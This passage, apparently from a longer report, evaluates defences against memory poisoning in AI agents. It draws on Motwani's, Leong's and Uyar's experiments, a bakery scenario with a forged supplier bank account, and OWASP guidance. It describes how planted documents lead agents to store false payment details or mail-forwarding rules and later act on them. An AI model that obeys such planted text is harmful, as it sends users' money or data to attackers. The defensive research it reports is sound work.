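With these rules, no planted item succeeded on five of the models. On Llama, 4.7% succeeded, all because the simulated user approved a bad prompt. Motwani had set the user to do this one time in ten. When the user approved half of the bad prompts, Llama's rate rose to 15.3%. Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku stayed at zero because they never proposed using an untrusted entry for an action, so the user had nothing to approve by mistake.

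The main cost was interruptions. Without an attacker, each run had 105 requests and 15 genuine facts that came from outside documents. The agent had to involve the user the first time it needed each of those facts, which gives the share of requests it could complete alone:

$1 - \frac{15}{105} \approx 86\%$

With the defence, all six models ended up at 86%, which was 3 to 14 points below their results without it. The drop grows with the number of outside facts an agent relies on, not with how often it uses them. An assistant that pays the same ten suppliers every month would soon stop asking, while one that deals with new customers all day would keep asking.

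Gemini interrupted the user with an open question in 13% of requests. Llama never did, so the software showed the user about ten confirmation prompts per 100 requests. A confirmation is probably easier to answer, since the user only has to check a number, but it is also easier to approve without reading.

Some facts were also lost. Between 1% and 7% of requests needed a detail that the model had never saved or that had expired. Confirming a fact prevents it from expiring, because the fact then counts as the user's own.

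These drawbacks are probably greater in practice. Motwani's simulated user always knew the right answer and gave it at once. A real user might look for the supplier's account number and copy it from the same fraudulent email. The planted texts were also simple and didn't adapt to the defence, so the low attack rates may not hold against a determined attacker.

### Checks on the final action

Motwani's experiment also shows how useful a guardrail can be after memory has been compromised. Llama saved every planted item, but none led to a wrong payment or a leak when the simulated user never approved a bad prompt.

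Leong's results suggest the same for a simple output check. All 1,919 successful attacks in the main experiment sent mail to the attacker's address, although the user's request named only the team's address. A program that stopped mail to any address the user hadn't supplied would have blocked all of those messages. It would also have worked when a model got the instruction from the document store, because the recipient is the same either way. Leong didn't test such a check. Prompt hardening contained almost the same rule, but as a sentence in the instructions that the model could ignore, whereas a program that controlled the send button would have enforced it.

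This check would interrupt anyone whose agent legitimately keeps a contact list, though a confirmation prompt would let them approve the message. Looking only for a suspicious pattern of activity would be worse. In related work, Leong found that agents often read a memory and then send an email during ordinary tasks, just as they do in the attack. Flagging this sequence would raise false alarms on 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless runs, depending on the model.

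An output check needs a clear definition of what the agent must not do. It can compare a recipient or an account number with an approved list, but it has little to compare a mildly biased recommendation with. It also has to work every time, because blocking a payment doesn't remove the false account number from memory.

### When a false note has become a summary

Suppose a bakery owner uses an assistant to pay bills. On Monday, the assistant reads a forged email and saves a note that the flour supplier has a new bank account. On Wednesday, the owner mentions that the rent has gone up to £1,900, and the assistant saves that too. On Friday, it condenses the week's notes into a summary that includes both.

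On Saturday, the supplier phones to ask about a strange payment request, and the owner deletes Monday's note. The following week the assistant reads Friday's summary and prepares to pay the wrong account.

| Repair | Wrong account | New rent |
|---|---|---|
| Delete Monday's note | Still in the summary | Kept |
| Restore the memory from Sunday | Gone | Lost, unless the assistant processes Wednesday's message again |
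| Remove the note and the summary, then write a new summary from the remaining notes | Gone | Kept |

The last method is best for the owner, but it requires a record of which notes went into the summary. None of the three methods would recover money the assistant had already sent.

Deleting by name is unreliable even without a summary. Four of the models in Leong's experiment usually saved the malicious document as more than one entry. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, stored the forwarding rule and the attacker's address separately, so deleting the rule would have left the address in memory.

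Motwani tested repair by withdrawing every malicious document at the end of each run. Between 67% and 93% of the saved items remained, depending on the model, when the system kept no record of their origin, and none remained when it labelled them by origin. But the labels applied to whole sessions, so withdrawing a document could also remove a genuine fact the agent had saved in the same session. Motwani did not count those losses, but cites another benchmark, *MemSecBench*, as finding that repairs often remove harmless memories too.

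### Removing and replaying

Uyar, in *Selective Revocation and Replay*, tries to keep the harmless memories. Each stored item records the items it came from. Once someone has identified a set of malicious sources $R$, the software finds everything that descends from them:

$D(R) = \{\, m : m \text{ has an ancestor in } R \,\}$

It withdraws all of $D(R)$ from use, then repeats the steps that wrote those memories, leaving out the malicious inputs. In the bakery, this would mean writing Friday's summary again without Monday's note. If the software can't safely repeat only the writing steps, it restores an earlier copy of the memory and reruns everything since then.

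Uyar compared this with other repairs on eight short series of tasks. The main comparison used a scripted agent to make the results repeatable. The table covers attacks that gave the agent an explicit instruction. "Searchable" memory consists of separate entries that the agent looks up, and "summary" memory is one text that the agent keeps rewriting.

| Repair | Attack still succeeded | Harmless facts kept | Model calls, searchable | Model calls, summary |
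|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Delete the malicious source | 0% | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Reset all memory | 0% | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Withdraw descendants without replay | 0% | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Roll back and rerun | 0% | 75% | 17 | 17 |
| Selective replay | 0% | 75% | 9 | 17 |

Deletion stopped the attack here, unlike in the bakery, but only by discarding the harmless facts too. Withdrawing the affected entries without replaying anything had the same result, so the replay is what preserved useful memory.

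The call counts include later work, since the agent made eight calls even with no repair. With searchable memory, selective replay added one call to those eight and rollback added nine. With summaries, selective replay had no advantage, because the software always determined that it couldn't repeat the writing steps alone and fell back to rollback. Uyar's method is therefore least efficient on problems like the bakery's.

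Uyar also ran two of the task series three times each with a real model, Qwen-2.5-14B. In one, a malicious file contained an instruction to consult a restricted document about travel expenses. The agent saved this as a note, along with a genuine fact about reimbursement. Selective replay withdrew four entries and repeated two writing steps. The agent then went back to the public travel policy and still remembered the genuine fact. The attack continued in all six runs without repair and stopped in all six with it.

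Six runs of one small model are not much evidence, and Uyar told the software which file was malicious. In practice, finding that file might take most of the effort. The bakery owner found out only because the supplier happened to call. If the owner had blamed the wrong email, the repair would have removed good memories and left the bad one.

### OWASP's entry on memory poisoning

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance, lists "Memory & Context Poisoning" sixth among the main risks to AI agents in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (OWASP, 2025). The list was published in December 2025 with contributions from more than 100 experts. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, summarise the risk as poisoning that changes behaviour long after the original interaction, and give an attack on Gemini's memory as their example.

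In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-leader of the entry argues that stored context deserves as much scrutiny as passwords and running code. The main example is Cisco's attack on Claude Code. The user had approved the installation, but nothing in the request suggested that the installation would also change the agent's memory in other projects.

Velida's *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents* checks a personal health app against the entry's nine recommendations and quotes several of them, including scanning new memories before saving them, keeping users' sessions separate, storing data no longer than necessary and recording sources. The results above suggest that recording sources is more reliable than scanning, at least when a false memory looks like an ordinary fact.

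Another recommendation is to stop an agent from automatically treating its own output as trusted memory. This addresses the bakery's summary, but it is hard to follow completely. Velida's app doesn't save raw tool results, which removes one route for malicious text. But it does save the agent's replies, and when the user reopens an old conversation, those replies return to the context, including any that repeated malicious text.

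OWASP also has a reference program for this entry. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, the program checks every read from and write to memory for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets and changes to protected memory entries. It can allow, redact, quarantine or block the text. It could miss a plain false statement about a supplier, but if the bakery had protected the memory entry with the supplier's account number, an attempt to change that entry could raise an alert.

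The program also takes snapshots, so an operator can restore an earlier version of the memory. For the bakery, Sunday's snapshot would have the supplier's correct account and the old rent.
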